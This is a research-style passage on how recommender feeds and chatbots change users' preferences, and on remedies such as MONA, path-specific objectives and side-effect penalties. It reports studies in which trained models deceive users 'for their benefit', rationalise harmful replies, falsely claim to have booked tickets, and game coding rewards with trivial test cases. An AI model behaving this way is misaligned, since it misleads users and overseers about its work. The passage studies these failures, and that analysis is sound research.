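A news feed can also look more successful than it is. Suppose its designers want to help readers find news they value, but train it to increase clicks over the following year. During that year, readers' average score on a partisanship questionnaire rises from 40 to 48 out of 100, and their satisfaction with the feed rises from an average of 6.0 to 6.8 out of 10. These invented figures are consistent with four different explanations.

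| Diagnosis | Why readers became more partisan | Why satisfaction rose |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation against the stated goal | Partisan readers click more, so the feed learned to make readers partisan | Something unrelated, such as a faster app |
| Side effect | The feed chose posts for their immediate clicks, and the posts also changed opinions | Readers enjoyed the posts |
| Mimicry of the stated goal | Partisan readers click more, so the feed learned to make readers partisan | Readers with new tastes like what the feed shows them |
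| Outside cause | There was an election | The election made the news more interesting |

Manipulation against the stated goal and mimicry involve the same incentive. They differ in whether changing the readers raised their satisfaction. If it did, the manipulation will appear as a success in the company's own survey.

Like a click rate, either average can also rise because certain readers leave the feed. Average satisfaction rises if unhappy readers leave, and average partisanship rises if moderates do. The company therefore has to follow the same people throughout, including those who stop using the feed.

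More than one diagnosis may be partly right. Readers may also have become more partisan for reasons they would endorse, such as learning what a party did in office. That would not be manipulation, even if it increased engagement with the feed.

### Would the change have happened anyway?

To check whether the feed caused the change, the company should pick readers at random, pay them to stop using it, and compare them with those who continue. Random selection matters because people who leave by choice may be the ones who disliked the feed's politics. If the average score of those paid to stop goes from 40 to 46 over the same year, then six of the eight points came from something other than the feed, presumably the election.

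Researchers have run experiments like this on Facebook. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites one from 2018 in which deactivating people's accounts reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 American election, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Donald Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

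Leaving a feed may not undo its effects. If readers became partisan in their first month and stayed that way, those who leave a year later will be just as partisan as those who remain, and comparing the two groups will miss the feed's effect. Giving the feed to some new users and withholding it from others avoids this problem. Facebook's long-running group of users who see almost no ads has a similar design, because they were assigned to it when they joined.

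The choice of baseline also involves a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues ask what we should conclude if people would have become more polarised without the system. Readers who give up the feed may watch more cable news, for example, and cable channels have their own incentives to make viewers partisan. The score of 46 is where readers would have ended up without the feed, which may not be good for them either. Using each reader's starting point as the baseline instead would wrongly count someone who has learned something from the news as manipulated by the feed.

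### Would a feed with nothing to gain do the same?

The remaining two points show that the feed influenced its readers, but not that it gained anything by doing so. To find out, engineers could compare it with a second feed, trained in a model of the readers in which posts have no effect on later preferences. The simulated readers' preferences would still change because of the election. But the second feed could not learn to change people for the sake of later clicks, because posts would not change anyone's preferences during its training. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering relies on this kind of comparison.

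The company could then give each feed to a random group of real readers for a year.

| Group | Partisanship at the start | Partisanship after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to stop using the feed | 40 | 46 |
| Feed trained as if posts could not change preferences | 40 | 47 |
| Original feed | 40 | 48 |

The second feed makes readers one point more partisan, which is a side effect because nothing in its training rewarded changing them. The original feed makes readers two points more partisan, and the incentive is the likely cause of the extra point. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, the company would need about 6,300 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% significance level.

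Two feeds can also differ by chance, even with the same objective and data, so the engineers should train several of each kind. If they chose the original feed for its clicks in a long test, it may have got more clicks by changing people, since selection can reveal a hidden incentive, as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. They would then have to choose the comparison feed without such a test, or the same incentive would return.

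The test depends on an accurate model of the readers. If the model is poor, the second feed may recommend worse articles, and readers may stay less partisan because they use it less. Outsiders can't run the test unless the company gives them its training system and data.

### When a change counts as intended

*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a causal definition of intention, which separates the effects that explain a choice from those that only follow from it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he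 would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Sometimes no single reason is enough to motivate an action. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, but she wouldn't give for only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore uses a set of outcomes that would together make another action just as good. No smaller part of the set may be enough, so irrelevant effects, such as getting the charity's newsletter, don't count as intended.

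Suppose the news feed has to choose between an ordinary post and an angry one that makes the reader more partisan. The table gives the expected clicks today plus the expected clicks later in three invented cases.

| Case | Angry post | Ordinary post | Ordinary post, if the reader becomes partisan anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisanship brings later clicks | 0.3 + 5.3 = 5.6 | 0.4 + 5.0 = 5.4 | 0.4 + 5.3 = 5.7 |
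| Anger brings clicks today | 0.5 + 5.0 = 5.5 | 0.4 + 5.0 = 5.4 | 0.4 + 5.0 = 5.4 |
| Both | 0.5 + 5.3 = 5.8 | 0.4 + 5.0 = 5.4 | 0.4 + 5.3 = 5.7 |

When the angry post gets extra clicks only by making the reader partisan, the feed chooses it, but would do better with the ordinary post if the reader were going to become partisan anyway. The feed therefore intends to make the reader partisan. When the angry post's only advantage is that it gets more clicks today, the feed would choose it even if the reader were going to become partisan anyway, so the partisanship is a side effect.

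When the angry post has both advantages, guaranteeing the partisanship does not make the ordinary post as good, because the ordinary post still gets fewer clicks today. Guaranteeing only today's clicks would give it 5.5, less than the angry post's 5.8. It would reach 5.8 only if the partisanship were guaranteed and it also got 0.5 clicks today, so the definition counts both outcomes as intended. But a feed trained as if posts could not change preferences would also choose the angry post, which gets more clicks today. The two tests therefore disagree in this case, and removing the incentive to change the reader would not protect the reader.

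The paper also proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram has the kind of path required for an instrumental control incentive. A feed therefore can't intend to change opinions that have no effect on its reward.

An observer can test for intention without knowing a system's goal, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. With a language model, editing the conversation can be enough. In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but continued if the user had said "apple".

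The method can go wrong when an edit changes more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the method, this would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

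Testing a news feed by giving it the record of an already partisan reader has a similar problem. Such a reader would also click on different posts today, so any personalised feed would show them different posts. A cleaner test would be to retrain the feed in a simulation where readers become partisan whatever they see, and check whether it still shows them as many angry posts. Even then, the definition assumes that the system adapts sensibly to such changes, and it is unclear how far real systems do.

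### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Reading a system's explanation of its own behaviour would be easier than any of these tests. Most feeds can't give one, but language models can. Williams and colleagues trained one of their therapy chatbots on users of whom 10% were gameable, meaning they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot wrote no reasoning during training, but afterwards they had it reason privately in writing before each reply. They then compared its reasoning for two copies of the same user, one with a gameable user's traits and one without.

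In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so. Quite often it was willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. Writing out its reasoning almost never led the model to abandon a harmful reply, and when the researchers asked it to justify such a reply afterwards, it tended to describe the reply as harmless. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of constructing arguments for what one already wants to do.

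Training had rewarded the replies, so it put no pressure on the written reasons to match whatever produced the replies. The researchers speculate that the model absorbed the justifications it had learned to give users and repeated them in its private reasoning.

A caring explanation is therefore very weak evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose that a harmless model's reasoning sounds caring 99% of the time and a manipulative model's does so 95% of the time. An auditor who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is manipulative should lower that estimate only to about 19% after reading a caring explanation.

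An openly manipulative explanation is more informative, but it isn't proof either, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. It is safer to rely on the model's behavior. If the model encourages one copy of a user to take drugs and warns the other against it, the difference between the copies triggered the harm, whatever reasons the model gives.

### Asking people whether they endorse the change

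Readers may welcome a change even if the feed had an incentive to cause it. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One also needs to know people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, so a recipe site that changed this would be helping that author.

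People also care about how they change. A reader may be happy for good reporting to change her mind, but object if a feed does it by repeatedly making her angry. So the company should ask about both the result and the method.

Suppose the company asks 1,000 readers before the year begins whether they want to become more partisan, and asks them after it ends whether they are glad they did.

| | Glad afterwards | Not glad afterwards |
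|---|---|---|
| Wanted the change beforehand | 150 | 100 |
| Did not want it beforehand | 500 | 250 |

The company would find that 65% of readers approve of the change if it asked them only afterwards, but 25% if it asked only beforehand. Whether the change was manipulation depends largely on the 500 people who did not want it but were later glad of it.

Those 500 may have read good evidence and changed their minds. Or the feed may have changed the standards they judge themselves by, in which case their approval is also a result of its influence. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are fairly stable, since passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now but not their wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and so get them to approve of other changes, and that nobody knows how easy this would be.

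Relying on what people said beforehand avoids the problem, at least for those who had not yet used the feed. But it gives too much weight to what they thought before they knew the facts. For example, a reader can't say in advance whether she would welcome learning about a scandal she has never heard of.

The company could learn more about the 500 by telling them how the feed chose their posts and what it left out, and then asking again. It could also give similar people the same facts in a balanced article. If these people also became more partisan and were glad of it, the facts would probably explain the change. If few of them did, the feed's selection and repetition of posts would be a more likely cause.

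A change that users endorse can still raise moral questions. Carroll and colleagues note that respecting some meta-preferences may be unacceptable. For example, a reader might sincerely want to hate the other party more. A feed that helped him do so would not be manipulating him, but it could still do harm.

### What people wanted from Twitter's feed

In February 2023, researchers compared Twitter's ranking with what 806 American users said they wanted. Some users took part more than once. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown the person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked the person about all these tweets in random order.

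In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The ranked tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. When people were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

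For political tweets, Twitter's ranking matched people's stated preferences less well than showing the latest posts did. This is evidence that the proxy conflicts with the stated goal and that the ranking immediately affects readers' feelings. It doesn't show that those feelings lasted or that they improved the ranking's performance on the proxy. Angry tweets may get more replies immediately, in which case the hostility they leave behind would be a side effect.

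The researchers also reordered the roughly 20 tweets each person had seen according to that person's own answers. The top ten then contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents did not fall. A feed that gave people what they asked for could therefore satisfy them more while showing them less of the other side's views, which might also make them more partisan.

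### Political opinions on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before.

Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved an index of users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Users who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. But the ranked feed had no detectable effect on party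 identification, hostility between parties or well-being, so the study did not find that users became more partisan and more satisfied, as the readers in the invented example did.

Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found no detectable political effect from replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. In the new experiment, the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. This may explain both results. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched.

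This is good evidence that the ranking changed some people's opinions, and that an experiment that turns a feed off can miss a change that has already happened. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and may have reacted differently from other users for reasons the researchers could not measure. The effect also seems limited to Republicans and independents.

The experiment provides much less evidence about whether X's ranking gained from changing opinions. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Ranking that favours popular posts might promote conservative ones as a by-product, or X's owner might have wanted more of them. Either could change opinions without the ranking being rewarded for it. The rise in engagement doesn't settle this, because people may have used X more only because the posts were more interesting.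 The ranking gained from changing opinions only if the new opinions themselves made people use X more.

### Small effects on YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a website the researchers built to look like YouTube. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. In one version, three of the four recommended videos agreed with the one just watched, and in the other, two agreed and two disagreed. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

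The one-sided lists clearly affected what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions hardly changed. The largest significant effects were 0.03 for conservatives and 0.05 for moderates, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each appeared in only one of the three experiments. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned people sequences of videos that became steadily more extreme, and again found little change in attitudes.

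The experiments were large enough to detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04 in a session. But if each session moved someone by only 0.01, and the effects lasted and added up, 25 sessions would move that person a quarter of the way across the scale. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small groups of susceptible people. They also cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

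Other evidence suggests that much of the demand for extreme videos comes from viewers themselves. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of a study published in February 2024, said that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). This is consistent with the change happening anyway, although earlier recommendations may have helped form users' current tastes.

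Liu and colleagues set the balance of the recommendations themselves, so their experiments can't show what a trained system would learn. The results do show that an incentive to slant recommendations is different from an incentive to change opinions. In one experiment, one-sided lists increased viewing by 7.3 minutes among moderates who had started with a liberal video. In another, one-sided lists reduced viewing by 4.9 minutes among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Maximising viewing time would therefore favour slanted lists for the first group but not the second, whether or not anyone's opinions changed.

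The experiments on Twitter, X and YouTube measured influence on users, as the company did when it paid readers to stop using its feed. None of them included a feed trained as if posts could not change preferences, so they can't show how much of that influence came from an incentive to change preferences.

### The European ban covers effects as well as objectives

The European Union's AI Act does not always require proof of a system's objective or its designers' intent. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory text, refers to AI systems "with the objective to or the effect of materially distorting human behaviour". It adds that a company need not have intended to cause significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a change to the original proposal extended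 the ban to cases where the effect on behaviour is unintended.

Evidence of influence could therefore matter legally even if nobody can show an incentive. But an effect is only one of four conditions listed in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator:

- A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
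- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
- The system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The news feed might meet the third condition if its readers then voted differently, but the other conditions would be harder to meet. A regulator would have to show that choosing posts for clicks is a manipulative or deceptive technique, and that becoming two points more partisan is a significant harm. The recital's examples of harm concern physical health, psychological health and money. The recital also says that it may not be possible to assume a company intended to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors it could not control or reasonably foresee. A company might argue this about the six points that came from the election.

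A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs would be a much clearer case. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* include chatbots that promote self-harm among their examples, and call for chatbot providers to take proportionate steps against foreseeable manipulation before release. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines say regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe. In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, another article by the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

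## Which changes to objectives and training reduce suppression and manipulation

A fine or a ban may give a company a reason to fix its feed or chatbot, but engineers still have to decide what to change. They usually start with the metric the system optimises. If changing that isn't enough, they can change how far into the future the system optimises, stop rewarding it for changes in its users, penalise those changes, or alter its training data. Each of these can help, but several reduce one problem while making another worse.

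### Changing the measure

A better measure doesn't reward harmful shortcuts. For example, a support bot that wears customers down until they give up scores well if the measure is how many chats never reach a human, but badly if it is how many problems are solved a week later.

Collecting ratings later helps because users have had time to find out what actually happened. Suppose 90% of users give a thumbs up when a bot falsely says it has booked their flight, and 30% do when it admits that the booking tool failed. Training on these immediate ratings favours the lie. By the day of departure, 5% of the misled users are satisfied, compared with 50% of the others, so training on ratings collected then favours honesty.

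But delaying users' ratings can backfire if the system changes the standards that people judge by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them, so the first is worth −100 to him, but it makes him a believer, and each later one is worth +100. If he rates each recommendation as it arrives, showing him conspiracy theories beats doing nothing only over three or more recommendations (−100 + 100 + 100). If he rates everything at the end, showing him even one beats doing nothing, because by then he is a believer and likes the first one too.

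So a delayed question works best when it is about something the system can't easily influence. Asking whether the ticket arrived is safer than asking whether the customer is happy with the service. For a news feed, there may be no such fact to ask about.

Surveys also produce far less data than clicks. Companies often train a model to predict the missing answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings, and the system may then learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

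### Changing what the feed favours

Designers can also keep a feed but change which posts it promotes. A team led by William Brady tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and randomly assigned each of them to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

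- an engagement feed, which promoted the posts most likely to get a reaction
- a newest-first feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post a great deal.

Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts alone after the election. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

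The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

Northwestern University and Kellogg Insight disagree about how the diversified feed worked. Northwestern says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight says it made no judgement about content and only reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement ranking amplifies. This matters to designers because a feed that only reduces accounts' visibility doesn't need a toxicity detector, so it can't wrongly remove posts that a detector misclassifies.

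Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks is a short time. People may also enjoy a feed more but use it less. In the browser experiment described earlier, hiding toxic posts reduced time spent on Facebook, so a platform whose revenue depends on time spent might reject a feed that its users prefer.

Other experiments suggest that ranking can be changed for the better. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that using a language model to rerank hostile political posts in real time affected how people felt about the other side. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports benefits from simple ranking changes in an experiment presented in 2026. The university's researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary because platforms may avoid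 feeds that threaten their business.

### Changing the horizon

A longer horizon lets a system count the users it will lose by sending junk. It also gives the system time to profit from changing people. Carroll and colleagues separate three effects of lengthening it:

- The system can learn kinds of influence that take many steps.
- Influence that costs reward at first has more time to pay off.
- Long-term costs, such as lost trust, start to count.

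The first two make manipulation more likely, and the third makes clickbait and spam less attractive. They can conflict, as an invented example shows. A reader spends 10 minutes a day on an ordinary feed. On a clickbait feed, the reader spends 12 minutes the first day and 9 minutes every later day, because they trust it less. A third feed changes the reader's tastes over ten days. The reader spends 7 minutes a day on it during that time and 12 minutes a day afterward.

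| Horizon | Ordinary feed | Clickbait feed | Feed that changes the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 days | 100 | 93 | 70 |
| 30 days | 300 | 273 | 310 |
| 100 days | 1,000 | 903 | 1,150 |

The ordinary feed does best for horizons between 3 and 25 days. A designer who knew these figures could choose a horizon in that range.

There may be no horizon at which the ordinary feed is the best of the three, though. Suppose readers take longer to tire of clickbait, so that they spend 12 minutes a day on it for 40 days and 8 after that. Clickbait then beats the ordinary feed at any horizon below 80 days, and changing the reader beats the ordinary feed at any horizon above 25 days, so at least one of them always beats it. This could easily happen on a real platform, since people took months to respond fully to changes in ads and notifications.

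Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of models in which a user can change once and never change back. If the changed user yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user ever could, changing the user always earns more reward over a long enough horizon.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to combine a short horizon with foresight. The system maximises only

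immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. A news feed trained this way would get credit for a post if an editor expected it to serve the reader well over the next year. It would get nothing for the clicks that actually followed, so it would have no reason to prepare the reader to click more.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write test cases that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and it solved the real problems better although its measured reward was lower.

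The overseer must not base approval on an action's outcomes. When the researchers allowed this, the problem could return. The restriction is awkward for a company that relies on year-long tests to learn which notifications drive people away. An overseer can use general lessons from past tests, but automatically basing the reward on measured results would restore the system's incentive to influence them.

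MONA also can't stop a chatbot from flattering a user to get a good rating for a single reply, because flattery takes only one step. MONA may make a system less capable, since the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems.

### Removing the incentive

If neither a short nor a long horizon is safe, designers can keep the long one but stop the system from counting reward it gains by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's political views are an example.

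A *path-specific objective* excludes reward that the system gains by influencing a delicate part of its environment, such as a user's preferences. In the causal diagram of a feed, this means removing the path from posts through preferences to later clicks. To score a post, the system predicts later clicks as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action.

In the simplified political feed from earlier, showing eight opposing posts first raised total clicks over 30 recommendations from 12.0 to 17.3. A path-specific objective scores the same plan with the user's click probability on favoured posts held at its original 0.4. The eight opposing posts then bring 0.8 clicks and the other 22 posts bring 8.8, for a total of 9.6. This is less than the 12.0 clicks expected without the opposing posts, so the objective no longer rewards polarising the user.

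The feed can still respond to changes it did not try to cause. In another of the paper's examples, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long way round unless the person has already fallen in. Similarly, if an election makes a reader more partisan, the feed can show more partisan posts without having any incentive to cause that change.

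#### Why natural change is a problem

People's preferences change anyway, so the designer has to estimate what they would have been under the default. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating the user under a trusted alternative recommender, using a rule for how preferences normally develop, or assuming that preferences will stay as they are now.

Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the required quantity without further assumptions, because that would mean observing a reader who sees one series of posts while their preferences develop as if they had seen another. Designers therefore have to rely on a simulation, and an error in its model of people could leave some of the incentive in place.

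More fundamentally, a system with no incentive to influence users can still influence them. The researchers tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' toy news service, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three estimates slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But the drift continued, and even a random recommender caused some. The method protects people only if their preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence rarely does harm.

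The experiment also revealed a weakness in Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving learners between copies of the environment. In the news service, this reduced the drift at first because the learners improved more slowly, but they later became more accurate and caused more drift than before.

#### The same cut can bring back spam

Cutting a path makes the system ignore the losses that come through it as well as the gains. The junk notification from earlier gained 0.02 visits immediately but lost 0.05 over a year because it annoyed people. If the designer lists people's attitude to the app as delicate, the system no longer counts that loss, so it scores the notification at +0.02 and sends it. Listing people's willingness to click on ads as delicate would likewise have removed Google's reason to show fewer ads.

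Designers therefore have to protect things such as political opinions while still counting annoyance, and the two may be hard to separate in practice. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt left users' loyalty unprotected in their simulation because building loyalty through good service seems fine. The designer of a companion app might decide differently, since a lonely user's loyalty may need protecting.

### Limiting the change

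A designer can penalise a system for changing people instead of removing its reward for doing so. The penalty also covers influence that the system has no incentive to exert. Carroll and colleagues tested such a penalty in the 2022 study that proposed predicting a recommender's effects before launch.

They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's preferences and predicts how they would change under a new recommender. The researchers then define some "safe shifts", which are changes that they trust not to be a serious problem, and train the recommender to maximise

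r(current preferences) + ν₁ r(initial preferences) + ν₂ r(preferences under a random feed)

r measures how engaging the chosen items are to someone with the preferences in brackets, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. If a user's preferences have changed, a recommender that gives them what they now want scores well on only the first term. To score well on all three, it has to choose items the user would also have liked at the start and after using a random feed.

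The simulated users began with similar tastes. The researchers made users with certain other tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table shows each recommender's total across the three terms, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
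| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up with items they would originally have disliked. The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to the safe shifts. When the researchers trained the penalised recommender on predicted users instead of simulated ones, it still reached a sum of 15.52.

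The penalised recommenders were trained to raise the sum, so a high sum alone doesn't prove that users are better off. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30% (from 7.49 to 5.28). The paper calls this reduction slight, but few companies would accept it willingly. The simulation also assumed that the designers knew how preferences lead to choices, which they would have to guess for real people.

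The penalty may also miss changes that only strengthen an existing taste. In the simplified political feed, the polarised user still likes the same posts, only more. If clicks under current and initial preferences count equally, polarising the user scores 17.3 + 9.6 = 26.9 and leaving them alone scores 12 + 12 = 24. Leaving them alone scores higher only if initial preferences get more than about 2.2 times the weight of current ones.

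#### Choosing the baseline

Any limit on preference change needs a baseline, and none of the obvious ones works in every case. Initial preferences are simple to use, but they count everything a person learns as a deviation and can hold people to plans they have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to dislike it.

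A random feed lets preferences develop, but people would not otherwise use one, and it may cause harm itself. If the political feed were random, a third of its posts would come from the opposing side, so the user would see eight of them in about 24 recommendations, enough to become fully polarised. The penalty would then treat that polarisation as natural.

*Constructive Alignment* instead proposes a budget that limits both the total shift away from a baseline and the shift in any single step, so that people can change but not too far or too fast. Someone still has to choose the baseline, because the appropriate one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. The budget also has to apply to each person separately, because if 2% of users shift by a full point on some scale and nobody else changes, the average shift is only 0.02.

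A stricter rule allows influence only if it leaves the person at least as well off as they would be without the system, judged by every set of preferences they could come to have. A maths tutor might pass this test. But Carroll and colleagues found that in several of their examples, including Bob's, the only system that passed did nothing. They compared eight objectives, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful.

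Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences could ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone who watched one musical out of curiosity could correct the inference that they like musicals. Asking users handles welcome changes better than a fixed baseline does, but a system might still influence what they consent to.

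### Penalising side effects in general

The remedies above require designers to say which changes in people matter. Research on side effects has looked for a penalty that works without such a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

task reward − β × deviation

at each step. The deviation measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to bring about each possible state of the world. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the agent walks round it. If the task is to make an omelette, the reward for breaking the eggs can outweigh the penalty.

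Some baselines create new incentives. If the baseline is the world at the start, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. In one simulated restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

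*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a related penalty in much larger simulated worlds. Penalizing changes in the agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects, and the agent still completed its task.

#### Why the penalty may protect spam

A general penalty does not account for which messages people want. Permanently deleting spam makes some states of the mailbox unreachable, just as permanently deleting a letter from a friend does.

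In the earlier mail network example, a wanted message costs 1 unit to carry and a spam message costs 0.5. If the software is rewarded only for cutting costs, it deletes both kinds when the penalty per deletion is below 0.5 and keeps both when the penalty is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, it deletes the wanted mail and keeps the spam, because deleting spam saves less. No value of β makes it delete only the spam. If spam cost 1.5 units instead, a penalty between 1 and 1.5 would work, but only because spam would cost more to carry than wanted mail.

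The designer could add a reward for removing unwanted messages, as with the eggs in the omelette. But the system would then have to recognise unwanted messages, and a system that can do this has much less need for a general penalty. The penalty is more useful for favouring steps that people can reverse. People can still retrieve a message from a spam folder, so moving it there incurs little or no penalty and does less harm than deletion if the software has made a mistake, although it saves less storage.

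The same problem arises with manipulation. If the measured state of the world includes people's beliefs, a general penalty discourages a chatbot from correcting a user's mistake as well as from misleading them.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished agents. The paper instead tries training agents on examples of actions to avoid. This training did not teach any of the agents to ask which contact the user meant when the task left it unclear.

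### Filtering the data and adding safety training

Developers who still want to train a chatbot on users' ratings can try to keep harmful conversations out of the training data. Williams and colleagues had a second language model check conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried giving this model a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the vetoed replies as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

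In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming to have booked a ticket. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

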